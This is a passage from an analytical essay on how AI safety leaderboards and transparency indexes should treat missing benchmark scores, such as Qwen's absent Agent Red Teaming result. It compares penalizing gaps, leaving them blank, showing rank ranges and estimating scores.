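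A developer that has no result may have chosen not to get one. Matthews and Postlewaite (1985), in *Quality Testing and Disclosure*, let sellers decide whether to test their products, and found that sellers will forgo testing only if they would have to disclose the results. If disclosure is mandatory, a silent seller must have no result, so customers have no reason to suspect it of hiding a bad one. Without that rule, customers can't tell whether a silent seller has no result or is hiding one, so they are suspicious of untested products too. On this reasoning, a scorecard should penalize a missing result whether or not the developer is hiding one.

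A scorecard that counts missing results against developers also needs to specify the test. *Test Design and Minimum Standards* (DeMarzo, Kremer and Skrzypacz, 2018) models a seller who starts out uninformed and chooses which test to pay for, and finds that simple pass/fail tests are likely to dominate the market. Heavier penalties also don't always increase disclosure. In the model of legal liability in *Optimal disclosure decisions when there are penalties for nondisclosure* (Dye, 2017), sellers disclose less often as the damages for withholding information rise.

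### Scorecards that already penalize silence

Transparency indexes give no credit for undisclosed information. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) scored 13 AI companies out of 100 on what they disclose about their data, computing power, models and the effects of those models. A company earns a point for an indicator only if it discloses enough to satisfy it. For example, AI21 Labs published its training compute, energy use and carbon emissions in 2024 but not in 2025, so the older figures no longer count as current disclosure.

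This index measures disclosure, so giving an undisclosed item a zero doesn't require guessing at anything hidden. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) scores companies' written commitments in a similar way. All 12 companies in it score 0% on letting outside evaluators write their reports independently and without suppression, because none has committed to doing so.

A company that refuses to help doesn't automatically get a zero. Wan and colleagues asked each company for a transparency report and gathered the information themselves for six, including Anthropic, xAI and DeepSeek. But a penalty can't affect companies that aren't in the table, and the team scored only 13 of the 23 companies it contacted.

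The Future of Life Institute penalizes silence more directly by making participation in its own survey one of ten indicators in the Information Sharing domain of its 2026 index. It emailed 35 questions to the nine companies in the index. Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, OpenAI and Z.ai answered, while xAI, Alibaba, DeepSeek and Mistral didn't.

Not answering survey questions can also lower a company's results elsewhere. FLI rates the quality of whistleblowing policies on 29 items, each from 0 to 10, and gives 0 where it has no information. Google DeepMind has no public policy of its own but averages 5.6 based on its survey answers. Z.ai returned the survey but skipped the whistleblowing section, and it averages 0.0. Mistral says it has a formal policy and an anonymous reporting channel, but it averages 0.5 because it hasn't published the policy and didn't answer the survey.

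FLI uses the opposite default for fine-tuning, which means training a finished model further. The indicator concerns whether outsiders could remove a model's safeguards, either through a fine-tuning service or by downloading the model's weights (the numbers that determine how it behaves). If a company has published nothing about either for its frontier models, FLI treats both as "not publicly accessible", which helps the company because that is the safer finding.

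There is a reason to treat the two cases differently, even though these defaults seem inconsistent. If a company had released a model's weights, people would be downloading them, so the lack of any public sign of a release is good evidence that it hasn't. An internal whistleblowing policy, however, can exist without any public sign of it. A missing safety score is more like the whistleblowing policy, because outsiders can't infer from the gap how the model would have done. The fine-tuning default also has a drawback for readers, because FLI's table lists "Frontier model weights protected" for six companies without marking which of these entries, if any, rest on the default.

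### What the worst possible score does to Qwen

Filling a gap with the worst score that a test allows is called worst-case filling. On Agent Red Teaming that score is 100. Adding 100 to Qwen's other five scores gives a total of 381.6, and dividing by six gives 63.6. Qwen drops from fifth place to seventh, behind Gemini at 57.70 and DeepSeek at 60.20 but still ahead of Mistral at 69.27. (The filled averages here are calculated from the figures that the Future of Life Institute published.)

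No model in the table did as badly as 100 on this test. Mistral has the worst measured score, 90.91, and giving Qwen that score results in an average of 62.1, which is still seventh. Any score above about 80 would put Qwen seventh, and three of the seven tested models scored higher than that. Seventh place is therefore plausible for Qwen, even though a score of 100 is an extreme assumption.

The size of the penalty depends on how many tests are missing and how good the other scores are. If a model lacks u of n tests, averages m on the rest, and the worst possible score is w, then:

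filled average = m + (u/n) × (w − m)

This adds 7.3 points for Qwen. If Claude Opus 4.7 had the same gap, it would lose 11.2 points, while Mistral would lose 5.8. A model with a better record loses more points for a single gap. Claude's real score on Agent Red Teaming is the second best in the table, so worst-case filling would have been especially unfair to it.

When a model has no results at all, the penalty alone determines its score. Meta's Muse Spark would get 100 on all six tests and finish last, about 31 points behind Mistral. Any other untested model would get the same 100, however it behaves. It isn't clear whether FLI's panel applied a penalty like this. Meta got a D- for Current Harms, below the C- of Z.ai and Alibaba, but that domain includes five indicators besides the four benchmarks that have no Muse Spark results.

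### Objections and replies

The evaluator may have caused the missing result. CAIS runs the tests on its dashboard, so Alibaba may have had nothing to do with Qwen's "N/A". The disclosure argument applies to a seller who chooses what to reveal, so it gives no reason to expect a bad score when someone else left the result out. Defenders of the penalty can reply that it is only a precaution, since a hospital choosing a model faces the same uncertainty whoever is responsible. This is reasonable for a customer, but less so for a public ranking that readers may take as a judgment on the company.

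A better reply is to give developers notice. Before publishing the first Foundation Model Transparency Index in 2023, the team sent companies their scores and let them contest the results, as Wan and colleagues describe. A leaderboard's publisher could similarly send each developer a list of its missing results, offer to run the tests, and penalize only the results that remain missing because the developer refused.

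Penalties also mix openness with safety. The Future of Life Institute concedes that poor transparency is hard to distinguish from poor practice because companies control what they disclose. Mistral's 0.5 for whistleblowing could reflect a bad policy or a good one that outsiders can't read. Defenders can argue that secrecy is itself a safety failing, because the public can't rely on protections that nobody can check. This argument is fairly convincing for company policies but less so for test scores, because whether Qwen resists attacks doesn't depend on whether CAIS has measured it. With its missing score filled in, Qwen would look identical to a model that earned 63.6 on six real tests, unless the table marked which scores were assumed.

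Small developers may also find testing harder to afford. According to the economics paper *Regulating Product Communication*, Bushee and Leuz found in 2005 that financial disclosure rules in over-the-counter markets raised costs enough to force smaller firms out. Smaller companies can still score well on openness. Wan and colleagues put Writer and AI21 Labs in their top group along with IBM, ahead of Google, Meta and OpenAI. But filling in a transparency report is much cheaper than, for example, running a controlled trial of whether a model helps novices make weapons.

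Cost is a weaker excuse for missing results on standard benchmarks, because the evaluator can pay for the runs, as the HELM team did. A small developer then mainly has to provide access, and penalizing it for refusing would be easier to justify than penalizing it for not commissioning an expensive study.

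## The view that gaps should be left unfilled

A third view is that Qwen's cell should stay empty, because a leaderboard reports measurements and any filled value is an untested claim. Whether that value is a worst-case score or an estimate, Qwen's average would rest partly on a test nobody ran.

The economist Charles Manski has developed this argument for missing data in general. *Coping with Inductive Risk When Theories are Underdetermined* (Manski, 2026) criticizes "incredible certitude", his term for exact conclusions that depend on unsupported assumptions. *A Decision Theoretic Perspective on Artificial Superintelligence* (Dominitz and Manski, 2025) describes imputation as replacing missing data with "artificially constructed values", and points out that the results depend critically on the assumptions behind those values. Stronger assumptions give more precise but less credible conclusions,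 which Manski calls the Law of Decreasing Credibility.

Someone who suspects Alibaba of avoiding Agent Red Teaming and someone who thinks CAIS ran out of time will disagree about what to put in Qwen's empty cell. They can still agree on the five scores that CAIS measured. Manski sees such common ground between people with different beliefs as a major benefit of weak assumptions.

A publisher that leaves a cell empty must still decide how to handle the model's average and rank. It can compare models only on tests they all took, give a range of possible ranks, or withhold the rank of any model with too few results.

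### Comparing models only on common tests

Averaging only the tests that every model took moves Qwen from fifth to seventh and avoids estimating any scores. But one missing result then removes a whole test. The eight models in the CAIS table have 47 of 48 possible scores, and this average uses 40 of them. The seven discarded scores are the table's only evidence on how well AI agents resist attacks, which may be what a company that deploys agents most wants to know.

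A missing row is a bigger problem. If Meta's Muse Spark is included, the nine models have no tests in common, so the publisher has to leave Muse Spark out.

The problem also grows with the number of models. If each cell is empty with probability p, independently of the others, a test of N models is complete with probability (1 − p)^N. HELM filled 96% of its cells for 30 models. If its gaps had been scattered at random, each test would have had a 29% chance of being complete, and only about five of the 16 core scenarios would have remained. HELM's actual gaps affected specific models, so leaving those models out would have saved some tests, but the models' rows would then be missing.

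Himmi, Irurozki and colleagues (2023), in *Towards More Robust NLP System Evaluation*, object that discarding data or ignoring certain tasks can bias evaluations and make them unreliable. The policy also gives developers a reason to refuse tests they expect to do badly on, because a refusal would remove their rivals' results on those tests from the comparison too.

A version that discards fewer results compares each pair of models on all the tests that both took. Grok and GPT-5.5 share six tests, and Qwen shares five with every other model. This works well in the CAIS table, where the seven fully tested models keep their published order and Qwen comes seventh, between DeepSeek and Mistral (calculated from the published figures). The gap in Qwen's results no longer moves Grok above GPT-5.5. With more gaps, however, model A may beat B on the tests they share, B may beat C, and C may beat A,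 in which case no ranking fits all three results.

### Giving a range of possible ranks

A publisher can also work out the best and worst average that a model could have. Suppose a model's average covers T tests, each scored from 0 to 100, and m of the scores are missing. Let S be the total of the scores it has. The missing scores add at least 0 and at most 100m to that total, so:

S/T ≤ average ≤ (S + 100m)/T

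The range between the lower and upper limits is 100m/T points wide. Economists call these limits worst-case bounds. Dominitz and Manski derive the same result for a population in which some people's outcomes are unknown. If outcomes run from 0 to 1, the range for the mean is as wide as the share of people with missing outcomes. Collecting more data in the same way doesn't narrow the range, because its width depends only on the share that is missing.

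Qwen lacks one of six scores. If the missing score is x, Qwen's average is (281.6 + x)/6, which runs from 46.9 to 63.6, a range of 16.7 points. The table shows the effect on its rank among the eight models, again calculated from the published figures.

| Qwen's score on Agent Red Teaming | Qwen's average | Qwen's rank | Tested models with a score in this range |
|---|---|---|---|
| Below 0.8 | 46.9 to 47.1 | 3 | None |
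| 0.8 to 45.5 | 47.1 to 54.5 | 4 | GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.7 |
| 45.5 to 64.5 | 54.5 to 57.7 | 5 | None |
| 64.5 to 79.8 | 57.7 to 60.2 | 6 | Gemini 3.1 Pro, GLM 5.1 |
| Above 79.8 | 60.2 to 63.6 | 7 | Grok 4.3, DeepSeek-V4-Pro, Mistral-large-2512 |

Qwen could therefore rank anywhere from third to seventh. Its published fifth place requires a score between 45.5 and 64.5, and none of the seven tested models scored in that range. Seven models are too few to rule out such a score, but fifth is an odd choice if the table can show only one rank.

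Qwen's gap also makes the ranks of four other models uncertain. Grok could be third or fourth, GLM fourth or fifth, Gemini fifth or sixth, and DeepSeek sixth or seventh. Printing all these ranges could mislead readers, because Grok's and GLM's overlap even though Grok is ahead of GLM on complete results. Only Qwen's position relative to the other models is uncertain. It would be clearer to rank the seven fully tested models and show separately where Qwen could fit among them.

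#### Ranges that are too wide to use

All six of Muse Spark's scores are missing, so its average could be anywhere from 0 to 100 and its rank anywhere from first to ninth. Dominitz and Manski give a similar example from a May 2024 election poll. Of the people who answered, 54.4% preferred Donald Trump, but fewer than 1.4% of those contacted had answered. Without assumptions about those who didn't answer, his support could have been anywhere from 0.7% to 99.4%.

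Manski recounts that William Cochran, Frederick Mosteller and John Tukey proposed a worst-case analysis of survey nonresponse in 1954, but that Cochran later decided the resulting values were too large to be useful. *Using Missing Types to Improve Partial Identification* (Jiang and Ding, 2018) also finds that worst-case bounds are often too wide to be informative. Manski replies that if the credible range is wide, researchers should accept that they can't draw the conclusion they wanted. His reply is convincing for Muse Spark, since readers shouldn't infer anything about its safety from a table with none of its scores.

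For Qwen, a modest assumption might narrow the range without filling in its missing score. One option is to assume that it would have scored between 41.50 and 90.91, the range of the seven tested models. That rules out third place but leaves fourth to seventh possible.

Another option is to assume that the missing values differ from the observed ones by no more than a set amount, which Dominitz and Manski call a bounded-variation assumption. Guaranteeing Qwen's fifth place would require assuming that its missing score is within about 8 points of its average on the other five tests. Of the seven tested models, only GPT-5.5 has an Agent Red Teaming score that close to its average on the other tests, so the assumption would be hard to defend.

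#### Choosing a model from a range

A wide range can still help someone who has to choose. Suppose a customer wants the model with the lower average and is deciding between Gemini, at 57.7, and Qwen, at 46.9 to 63.6. Dominitz and Manski discuss two common rules for such decisions. Under the maximin rule, the customer chooses the model with the better worst case, which is Gemini. Under the minimax-regret rule, the customer minimizes the most they could lose by choosing wrongly. They could lose up to 10.8 points with Gemini, if Qwen's average turned out to be 46.9, but at most 5.9 with Qwen, so they choose Qwen.

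The second answer depends on the range assumed for Qwen's missing score. If that score is limited to the range of the seven tested models, the greatest possible regret is 3.8 points for Gemini and 4.4 for Qwen, and both rules favor Gemini. Still, a hospital and a hobbyist could reasonably use different rules, which is a good argument against the publisher filling gaps with worst-case scores. If the publisher prints the range, a cautious customer can use its upper end, but printing only 63.6 imposes the worst-case choice on everyone.

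#### Ranges for noise

Several recent proposals use rank ranges for a different problem. A benchmark contains a limited number of questions, and another set might have produced another order. In *SOTA or Luck?*, Xu, Thomadsen and colleagues (2026) studied 173 models on SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 software engineering tasks. They drew 5,000 random samples of 268 tasks each, ranked all the models on each sample, and took the middle 80% of each model's ranks as its interval. Two models tied for the lead at 79.2%, and both had an interval of first to sixth. The method also groups models into the same tier when their intervals all share at least one rank, which put 13 models in the top tier. They recommend publishing the intervals next to the raw ranks.

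In *Rank Intervals for Leaderboards*, Neuhof and Benjamini (2026) start instead from pairwise comparisons. On each task, they count how many models are significantly better or worse than a given model to find that model's highest and lowest plausible ranks. They then combine these intervals to predict where the model would rank on a new task of the same kind. Their method assumes that every model took every task, so it can't be applied directly to a table with gaps.

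*SlopBench* (2026) reports rank intervals and has a rule against filling gaps. Roongta, Gaddipati and Huynh compare 18 models on how repetitive their writing is, using 112 tasks with up to ten answers each. They have 19,928 of the 20,160 expected answers and do not impute the rest. When they rescored the models on only the scenarios that all of them had completed, seven changed rank, but each stayed within its interval. With about 1% of answers missing, noise affected the rankings more than the gaps did. Only Mistral Large, in last place, kept its rank when the tasks were resampled.

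Qwen's range of third to seventh doesn't account for this kind of noise. A range that did would probably be wider, and the fully tested models should have ranges too.

### Withholding ranks below a coverage threshold

A simpler rule is to rank a model only if it has results on at least a stated share of the tests. The Future of Life Institute does something similar in its tables, but doesn't state a threshold. It includes an average for Qwen despite its missing score, but none for Muse Spark.

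The formula for worst-case bounds helps set the coverage threshold. If a model has results on a share c of the tests, its possible averages span 100(1 − c) points. A threshold of 80% therefore allows ranges up to 20 points wide. In the CAIS table, Gemini and DeepSeek are about 2.5 points apart. To keep every range narrower than that, coverage would have to exceed 97.5%, so a model in a table of six tests would need results on all six.

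Requiring complete results would remove Qwen's rank and leave the order of the other seven unchanged. In a larger table, the same rule could remove the ranks of about half of the models, for example if there were 16 tests and 4% of cells were empty at random. A single technical fault would leave a model unranked, even if the missing test made up a sixteenth of its average.

A looser threshold encourages developers to withhold bad results, as long as they report enough to be ranked. With six tests and an 80% threshold, a model can miss one test and still have a rank. If the developers of the seven fully tested models each withheld their worst result, every average would improve by between 4 and 9 points, and every model would still pass the threshold. Five of the seven would withhold the virology result, leaving virology scores only for Claude, Grok and Qwen (calculated from the published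 figures). The table would no longer show that those five models failed to refuse most of the hazardous questions, but it would still report 83% coverage for each of them.

This risk is greatest in scorecards compiled from developers' own results, but a developer might also be able to refuse CAIS access to its model. A publisher can reduce the risk by ranking only models that have taken certain required tests. If the virology test were required, a model that skipped it would not be ranked. But the publisher would have to decide which tests matter most, and developers could still skip the others.

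### Readers who rank the table anyway

The obvious objection to all these policies is that readers will rank the models themselves. The Future of Life Institute prints averages but no ranks in the CAIS table, so readers already have to do this. Sorting the averages takes a few seconds and puts Qwen fifth. Withholding a rank therefore achieves little if the table still includes an average such as 56.32.

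Research on how people read uncertain numbers gives this objection some support. *Effects of communicating uncertainty descriptions in hazard identification* cites earlier work in which laypeople largely ignored or misunderstood confidence intervals. *The effects of communicating uncertainty around statistics, on public trust* mentions a study in which the public didn't respond to the width of a range. Such readers might notice that Qwen's position is uncertain but treat "third to seventh" much like "fifth or sixth".

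Other evidence is more encouraging. The experiments in *The effects of communicating uncertainty on public trust in facts and numbers* found that, overall, people notice numerical ranges and their trust falls only slightly. In one experiment, people read an estimate of 1,484,000 unemployed, and some also saw a range of 1,413,000 to 1,555,000. The review *Communicating uncertainty about facts, numbers and science* reports that ranges suggested honesty and competence to 25–49% of participants across several studies, and dishonesty and incompetence to 8–20%. These studies dealt with subjects such as unemployment and health risks, so they are only indirect evidence of how people would read a leaderboard.

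A visible range at least limits what readers can infer, and it shows how bad the missing result could be without claiming that it is that bad. Someone who sees 56.32 for Qwen and 57.70 for Gemini will probably conclude that Qwen did better. Someone who sees "46.9 to 63.6" for Qwen can still guess, but the table no longer supports the guess. A blank limits inference less, because many participants in the disclosure experiments by Jin, Luca and Martin were too trusting when information was withheld.

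## The view that missing scores should be estimated

Ranking models in a single order when some scores are missing requires an assumption about those scores. For Qwen's missing score on Agent Red Teaming, the published average implies a value of 56.32, while worst-case filling uses 100. Giving each model a range of possible ranks avoids such an assumption, but many readers will still guess. The argument for estimating the score is that people will make an assumption anyway, so it should be explicit and use all the available data.

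An estimate of Qwen's missing Agent Red Teaming score can use both the seven tested models' results on that test and Qwen's results on the other five. None of the other methods combines these, so they leave out much of the data in the CAIS table. We can also check an estimation method by hiding known scores and seeing how closely it recovers them.

### Filling the gap with an average

The simplest estimate is the column mean, which is the average of the other models' scores on the same test. For Agent Red Teaming it is 71.67. With that score, Qwen would average 58.88 and come sixth, between Gemini and DeepSeek. (This and the other estimates for the CAIS table are calculated from the published figures.)

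Using the column mean for Qwen's missing score assumes that Qwen is a typical model, but its average on the five common tests is 7.94 points worse than that of the other seven models. Adding this difference to the column mean raises the estimate to 79.6. Qwen's average then rises to 60.20, and Qwen stays ahead of DeepSeek by only 0.03 points.

The last column below shows how far each kind of guess misses the seven known scores on average.

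| What fills the gap | Qwen's assumed score | Qwen's average | Qwen's rank | Average error for the seven tested models |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The model's own average | 56.32 | 56.32 | 5 | 23.6 |
| The worst possible score | 100 | 63.6 | 7 | 28.3 |
| The column mean | 71.67 | 58.88 | 6 | 20.3 |
| The column mean, adjusted for the model's other scores | 79.6 | 60.20 | 6 | 15.6 |

The adjusted column mean is the most accurate of the four, which supports the argument for using all the data. But with an error of 15.6 points in either direction, Qwen could rank anywhere from fifth to seventh.

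A single estimate can also hide which outcome is most likely. On Agent Red Teaming, GPT-5.5 scored 0.9 points below its average on the other tests, while Grok scored 51.6 points above its own. Adding each of the seven models' differences to Qwen's average in turn, with scores capped at 100, would place Qwen seventh four times, sixth twice and fifth once. The adjusted column mean places it sixth.

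Replacing missing scores with the column mean works very badly when a model's entire row is missing. If column means filled all six of Muse Spark's cells, Meta's model would average 53.1 and rank fourth of nine, ahead of five models that CAIS tested.

### Averaging over every possible order

Averages also give more weight to tests with widely spread scores. The seven Agent Red Teaming scores span 49 points, while the eight Machiavelli scores span 14, so Agent Red Teaming has much more influence on the published ranking. Himmi and colleagues avoid this by working with ranks. When they multiplied the scores on one task by a constant, rankings based on averages became steadily less reliable, but their method was unaffected.

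Their method considers every complete order that is compatible with the results. Suppose model A beat model B on a test that model C didn't take. C could have come first, second or third, so the possible orders are CAB, ACB and ABC. If all three are equally likely, A's average rank is 4/3, B's is 8/3 and C's is 2. The method then adds up each model's average ranks across the tests, which is a Borda count. The number of possible orders soon becomes enormous, so Himmi and colleagues derive a formula that avoids listing them.

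For Agent Red Teaming there are eight places where Qwen could fit among the seven tested models. It would come ahead of the model with observed rank r in r of those eight cases, and push that model down one place each time. The model's average rank is therefore:

r + r/8 = 9r/8

Qwen's average rank is 4.5, the midpoint of 1 and 8. The table below adds these figures to the ranks on the other five tests. Tied models each get the average of their places.

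| Model | Sum of ranks on the five common tests | Observed rank on Agent Red Teaming | Average rank over possible orders | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 14 | 1 | 1.125 | 15.125 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 15 | 2 | 2.25 | 17.25 |
| Grok 4.3 | 14 | 5 | 5.625 | 19.625 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 23.5 | 3 | 3.375 | 26.875 |
| GLM 5.1 | 24 | 4 | 4.5 | 28.5 |
| Qwen3.6-max-preview | 26.5 | None | 4.5 | 31.0 |
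| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 27.5 | 6 | 6.75 | 34.25 |
| Mistral-large-2512 | 35.5 | 7 | 7.875 | 43.375 |

Qwen comes sixth again, behind GLM and ahead of DeepSeek. This result is fairly robust, because Qwen would still be sixth if its actual rank on the missing test were anywhere from third to sixth. But the method assigns Qwen a rank of 4.5 without using its results on the other five tests. Its average rank on those is 5.3, so 4.5 is slightly generous. The totals also depend on which models are in the table, as in any Borda count.

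#### What happened when scores were deleted at random

Himmi and colleagues tested the method on four collections of language tasks: GLUE, SuperGLUE, XTREME and GEM. GLUE was the largest, with 105 systems and nine tasks. They deleted a share of the scores at random, ranked the systems again, and compared the result with the ranking from the full data. They measured agreement with Kendall's tau, which is 1 for identical rankings and around 0 for unrelated ones. Their method scored over ten points higher than averaging the available results, and its advantage was clearest when between 5% and 40% of the scores were missing.

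One of their examples, from XTREME, shows how badly plain averaging can misrank a system. The example has ten systems and four types of task, with 18 of the 40 scores missing. A system labeled M4 has only one score, 88.3 on classification, and four other systems scored higher there. M4 still comes second overall by plain average, because classification scores are generally high and it has no results on the harder tasks. The partial-ranking method puts it seventh.

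The same example shows a weakness of the new method. System M5 has no scores, but it comes sixth, ahead of M4 and of M9, which has three scores. The method gives an untested system the middle rank on every task, which places it above systems that were tested and did poorly. Muse Spark would benefit in the same way. With nine models in the CAIS table, it would get a rank of 5 on each test and a total of 30, which would put it fifth, just behind Gemini.

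These experiments measure how stable a ranking is when scores are missing, but they don't show that the full ranking was right. The two methods also often disagree. In the GLUE experiment, they ranked the same system first only 10% of the time.

#### When developers choose the gaps

A more serious limitation is that these experiments delete scores at random, while developers may withhold results because they are bad. Random deletion is equally likely to remove good and bad scores, so a middling guess is about right on average. If developers withhold bad results, the same guess is too favorable, and an experiment with random gaps can't detect this.

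The CAIS table shows how large the error could be. If every developer withheld its worst result, as in the earlier example, the only virology scores left would be Claude's 42.3, Grok's 43.9 and Qwen's 99.5. The publisher would then fill all five empty cells with the new column mean, 61.9. The real scores in those cells range from 84 to 100, so every estimate would be too favorable by at least 22 points.

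If each missing score were replaced with the test's average, any developer whose model scored below average would also gain by withholding the result. On Agent Red Teaming, that applies to Z.ai, xAI, DeepSeek and Mistral.

### Item response models

Schools have a similar problem when they compare pupils who sat different exams. A pupil with 60% on a hard exam may know more than one with 80% on an easy exam. Item response theory, a set of statistical methods from educational testing, deals with this by estimating the pupils' ability and the exams' difficulty together.

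Epoch AI, a research organization that studies trends in AI, uses this approach for its Epoch Capabilities Index. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, describe the original version. For model m and benchmark b, the expected score is:

score(m, b) = σ(α_b(C_m − D_b)), where σ(x) = 1/(1 + e^(−x))

C_m is the model's capability, D_b is the benchmark's difficulty, and α_b is the slope, or how quickly scores rise with capability. A model whose capability equals the benchmark's difficulty should score 50%. The function σ keeps every prediction between 0 and 100%.

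Models that took more than one benchmark link the different tests. If the same models score around 80% on one benchmark and 30% on another, the second is evidently harder, and the fitted equation can allow for this when it rates a model that took only the second. With too little overlap, the comparison becomes unreliable. Ho and colleagues had 1,324 scores for 179 models on 38 benchmarks, about a fifth of the possible model-benchmark pairs.

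Once we have an estimate of a model's capability, we can use the equation to predict its missing scores. Epoch AI's *Methodology* gives WeirdML and ARC-AGI the same difficulty, 145.4, but slopes of 0.08 and 0.21 respectively. A model with a capability of 150 should score 59% on WeirdML and 72% on ARC-AGI. If we knew only its WeirdML score, we could work back to a capability of 150 and predict the 72% on ARC-AGI.

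A single score is a weak basis for estimating a missing one. A model with a capability of 145 should get 49% on WeirdML and 48% on ARC-AGI. At that level, an error of 10 points in the WeirdML result would change the ARC-AGI prediction by 24 points.

#### How Epoch treats models with few results

Epoch leaves out models with too few scores. Ho and colleagues dropped every model with results on three or fewer benchmarks. The current version includes a model only if at least four of its scores fall between 10% and 90%, because scores near either end of the scale provide little information about a model's capability. Once a model qualifies, Epoch uses all its scores, including the extreme ones. Epoch also publishes a 90% credible interval for each model, the range that contains its capability with 90% probability if the statistical model is right.

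This rule would exclude Muse Spark if it were applied to the CAIS table with scores read as percentages. Qwen would just qualify, because four of its five scores are in the required range, all but its 99.5 on virology. Grok, DeepSeek and Mistral would also have exactly four scores in that range.

An item response model doesn't solve the problem of informative gaps either, because its equation doesn't include why a score is missing. Epoch AI acknowledges in its *FAQ* that developers may publish only their best results and that relying on those alone could bias the index. It tries to reduce the bias by running its own tests and collecting results from independent leaderboards, which report both good and bad scores.

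Its other main assumption is that one number can describe a model. This works reasonably well for capabilities. On benchmarks with more than 40 scores, the equation explained an average of 81% of the variation (R² = 0.81). But Ho and colleagues found that Claude models did better than predicted on SWE-bench Verified, a coding test, and several did worse than predicted on GeoBench, which involves images. A safety index of this kind would need models to have a general level of safety that shows up across different tests, and the evidence for that is much weaker.

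### How predictable safety scores are

Missing capability scores can be easy to predict. In *You Don't Need to Run Every Eval*, Zeng and Papailiopoulos (2026) collected public results for 84 models on 133 benchmarks into a table with 23.3% of its cells filled. Like the adjusted column mean, their method, BenchPress, first adjusts for the model and the benchmark. It then adds a correction based on two factors that it estimates from the whole table. The first is roughly general capability, and the second separates types of task, such as coding and competition mathematics.

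When Zeng and Papailiopoulos hid half of each model's known scores, BenchPress estimated the hidden scores with a median error of 4.6 points. For 27 newly released models, its median error was 4.83 points, using only older models' results and five scores from each new model.

An error of 4.6 points on Agent Red Teaming would change Qwen's average by less than 0.8, so estimation would be an attractive way to fill the gap if safety scores were this predictable. But the adjusted column mean has a median error of 13.6 points on the seven models with scores on that test. Seven models are too few for a precise comparison, and some of the difference may arise because BenchPress is a more sophisticated method with far more data.

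Most of the scores behind BenchPress are for mathematics, coding, tool use and general knowledge. Its one column labeled "Safety" is among the five benchmarks with the weakest link to the general capability factor. Zeng and Papailiopoulos also warn that popular models and popular benchmarks are overrepresented in their data, which breaks the usual assumption that the known scores are a random sample. Checks like theirs can use only published scores. *Unifying matrix completion across domains with a synthetically pretrained foundation model* (2026) notes in a similar experiment that the entries that are really missing provide no true values to test against.

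#### Predicting safety from capability

If safety scores followed general capability, a publisher could estimate missing ones from the many capability results that developers release. In *Safetywashing*, Ren, Basart and colleagues (2024) tested how closely the two are related. They used twelve benchmarks to rank 26 chat models by capability, then calculated how well that ranking matched the models' ranking on each safety test. In the selection of results below, a positive figure means more capable models tended to score as safer, and a negative one means they tended to score as less safe.

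| Safety test | Correlation with capability |
|---|---|
| ETHICS (recognizing everyday moral norms) | 82.2% |
| TruthfulQA (avoiding common misconceptions) | 81.2% |
| BBQ, questions with enough context to answer | 76.8% |
| Calibration error on general knowledge questions | 20.1% (with accuracy) |
| HarmBench with jailbreaks written by people | −31.4% |
| BBQ, ambiguous questions | −37.3% |
| Machiavelli | −49.9% |
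| Sycophancy (repeating the user's preferred answer) | −66.8% |
| WMDP (lack of hazardous biological knowledge) | −87.5% |

Ren and colleagues wanted safety tests that developers couldn't do better on simply by building more capable models, so they regarded a low or negative correlation with capability as a good sign. For predicting missing scores, however, a strong negative correlation is as useful as a strong positive one. A capability score would have predicted a model's hazardous biological knowledge well, but not how well it resisted jailbreaks.

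Of the tests in the table, calibration error and Machiavelli are closest to those that CAIS now uses, although CAIS uses a different measure from the Machiavelli test. Capability accounts for about 4% of the variation in ranks on calibration error and 25% on Machiavelli, compared with 68% on ETHICS (these shares are the squared correlations). The Future of Life Institute presents the CAIS tests' weak link to capability as a strength, but the weak link also makes missing scores on those tests hard to estimate.

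These results come from 2024, and many of the models were small by current standards, but more recent results are mostly similar. *PropensityBench* (2025) measures how inclined models are toward risky behavior when they work as agents. It found a correlation of only about 0.10 between a model's safety and its rating on LMArena, where users vote for the better of two answers. In *HEARSAYBENCH* (2026), a test about human rights in everyday life, GPT-6.1 Sol led all 15 models on capability by at least 0.54 points. Its score for avoiding harm was barely higher than that of Kimi K2.6, which was 1.06 points behind it on capability. Claude Opus 4.8 scored slightly lower on avoiding harm than the less capable Claude Sonnet 4.6.

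Even within one benchmark, whether a missing score can be estimated can depend on which measure the publisher reports. *Safety, or Just Capability?* (Wang, Han and colleagues, 2026) examined R-Judge, which asks a model to decide whether records of an AI agent's actions are unsafe. A measure covering both safe and unsafe records had a correlation of 0.71 with MMLU, a general knowledge test. The share of safe records that a model correctly recognized as safe had a correlation of only 0.16 with MMLU.

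#### Predicting one safety test from another

Wang and colleagues found little agreement between safety tests, so a model's other safety scores may not predict a missing one any better than its capability does. They compared 18 models from 2024 and 2025 on R-Judge, AgentHarm, which tests whether an agent will carry out harmful tasks, and InjecAgent, which tests resistance to prompt injections. The median correlation between benchmarks was 0.22. Meta's Llama 3.1 8B had the best AgentHarm score of all 18 models, 0.89, but one of the worst InjecAgent scores, 0.32, so estimating its InjecAgent score from its AgentHarm score would have produced a large error.

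They also looked for common factors behind the scores that stood out from what random data would produce, and found none. Eighteen models are too few to rule out a general safety factor, but the result does not support the single safety number that an item response model would need.

Estimating a missing score is more promising when another test measures nearly the same behavior. AgentHarm and a separate jailbreak test both measure how readily a model goes along with harmful requests, and their scores had a correlation of 0.72 after adjustment for the models' general knowledge. But with 19 models from a handful of developers, the plausible range for that correlation was 0.17 to 0.97.

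Wang and colleagues' results also show that correlations from small tables can mislead. Among their first seven models, those that did better on AgentHarm tended to do worse at recognizing safe records in R-Judge, with a correlation of −0.64. Across all 18 models, the correlation was 0.02. When they drew seven models at random from the 18, a quarter of the draws gave a correlation of at least 0.5, positive or negative.

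The CAIS table is just as small. Of the five common tests, miscalibration correlates best with the seven Agent Red Teaming scores, with a rank correlation of 0.79. Qwen's miscalibration score of 66.3 lies between GLM's and Mistral's, and interpolating between their Agent Red Teaming scores gives Qwen about 81, which would put it seventh. This estimate seems better informed than the column mean, but it depends on choosing the strongest of five correlations among seven models, and there is no obvious reason why overconfidence on academic questions should make an agent easier to attack.

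A partial test might be a better basis for an estimate. *How Benchmark Prediction from Fewer Data* (2025) used 19 benchmarks to compare 11 ways of predicting a model's full score from a small share of the questions. The simple method of running a random sample of questions and using regression to predict the rest beat most of the others. All the methods worked best among similar models, so an unusual new model could still be hard to predict. If CAIS could run even a fraction of Agent Red Teaming on Qwen, the estimate would at least be based on how Qwen itself responds to attacks.

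## Why models go untested, and what the gap says about their safety

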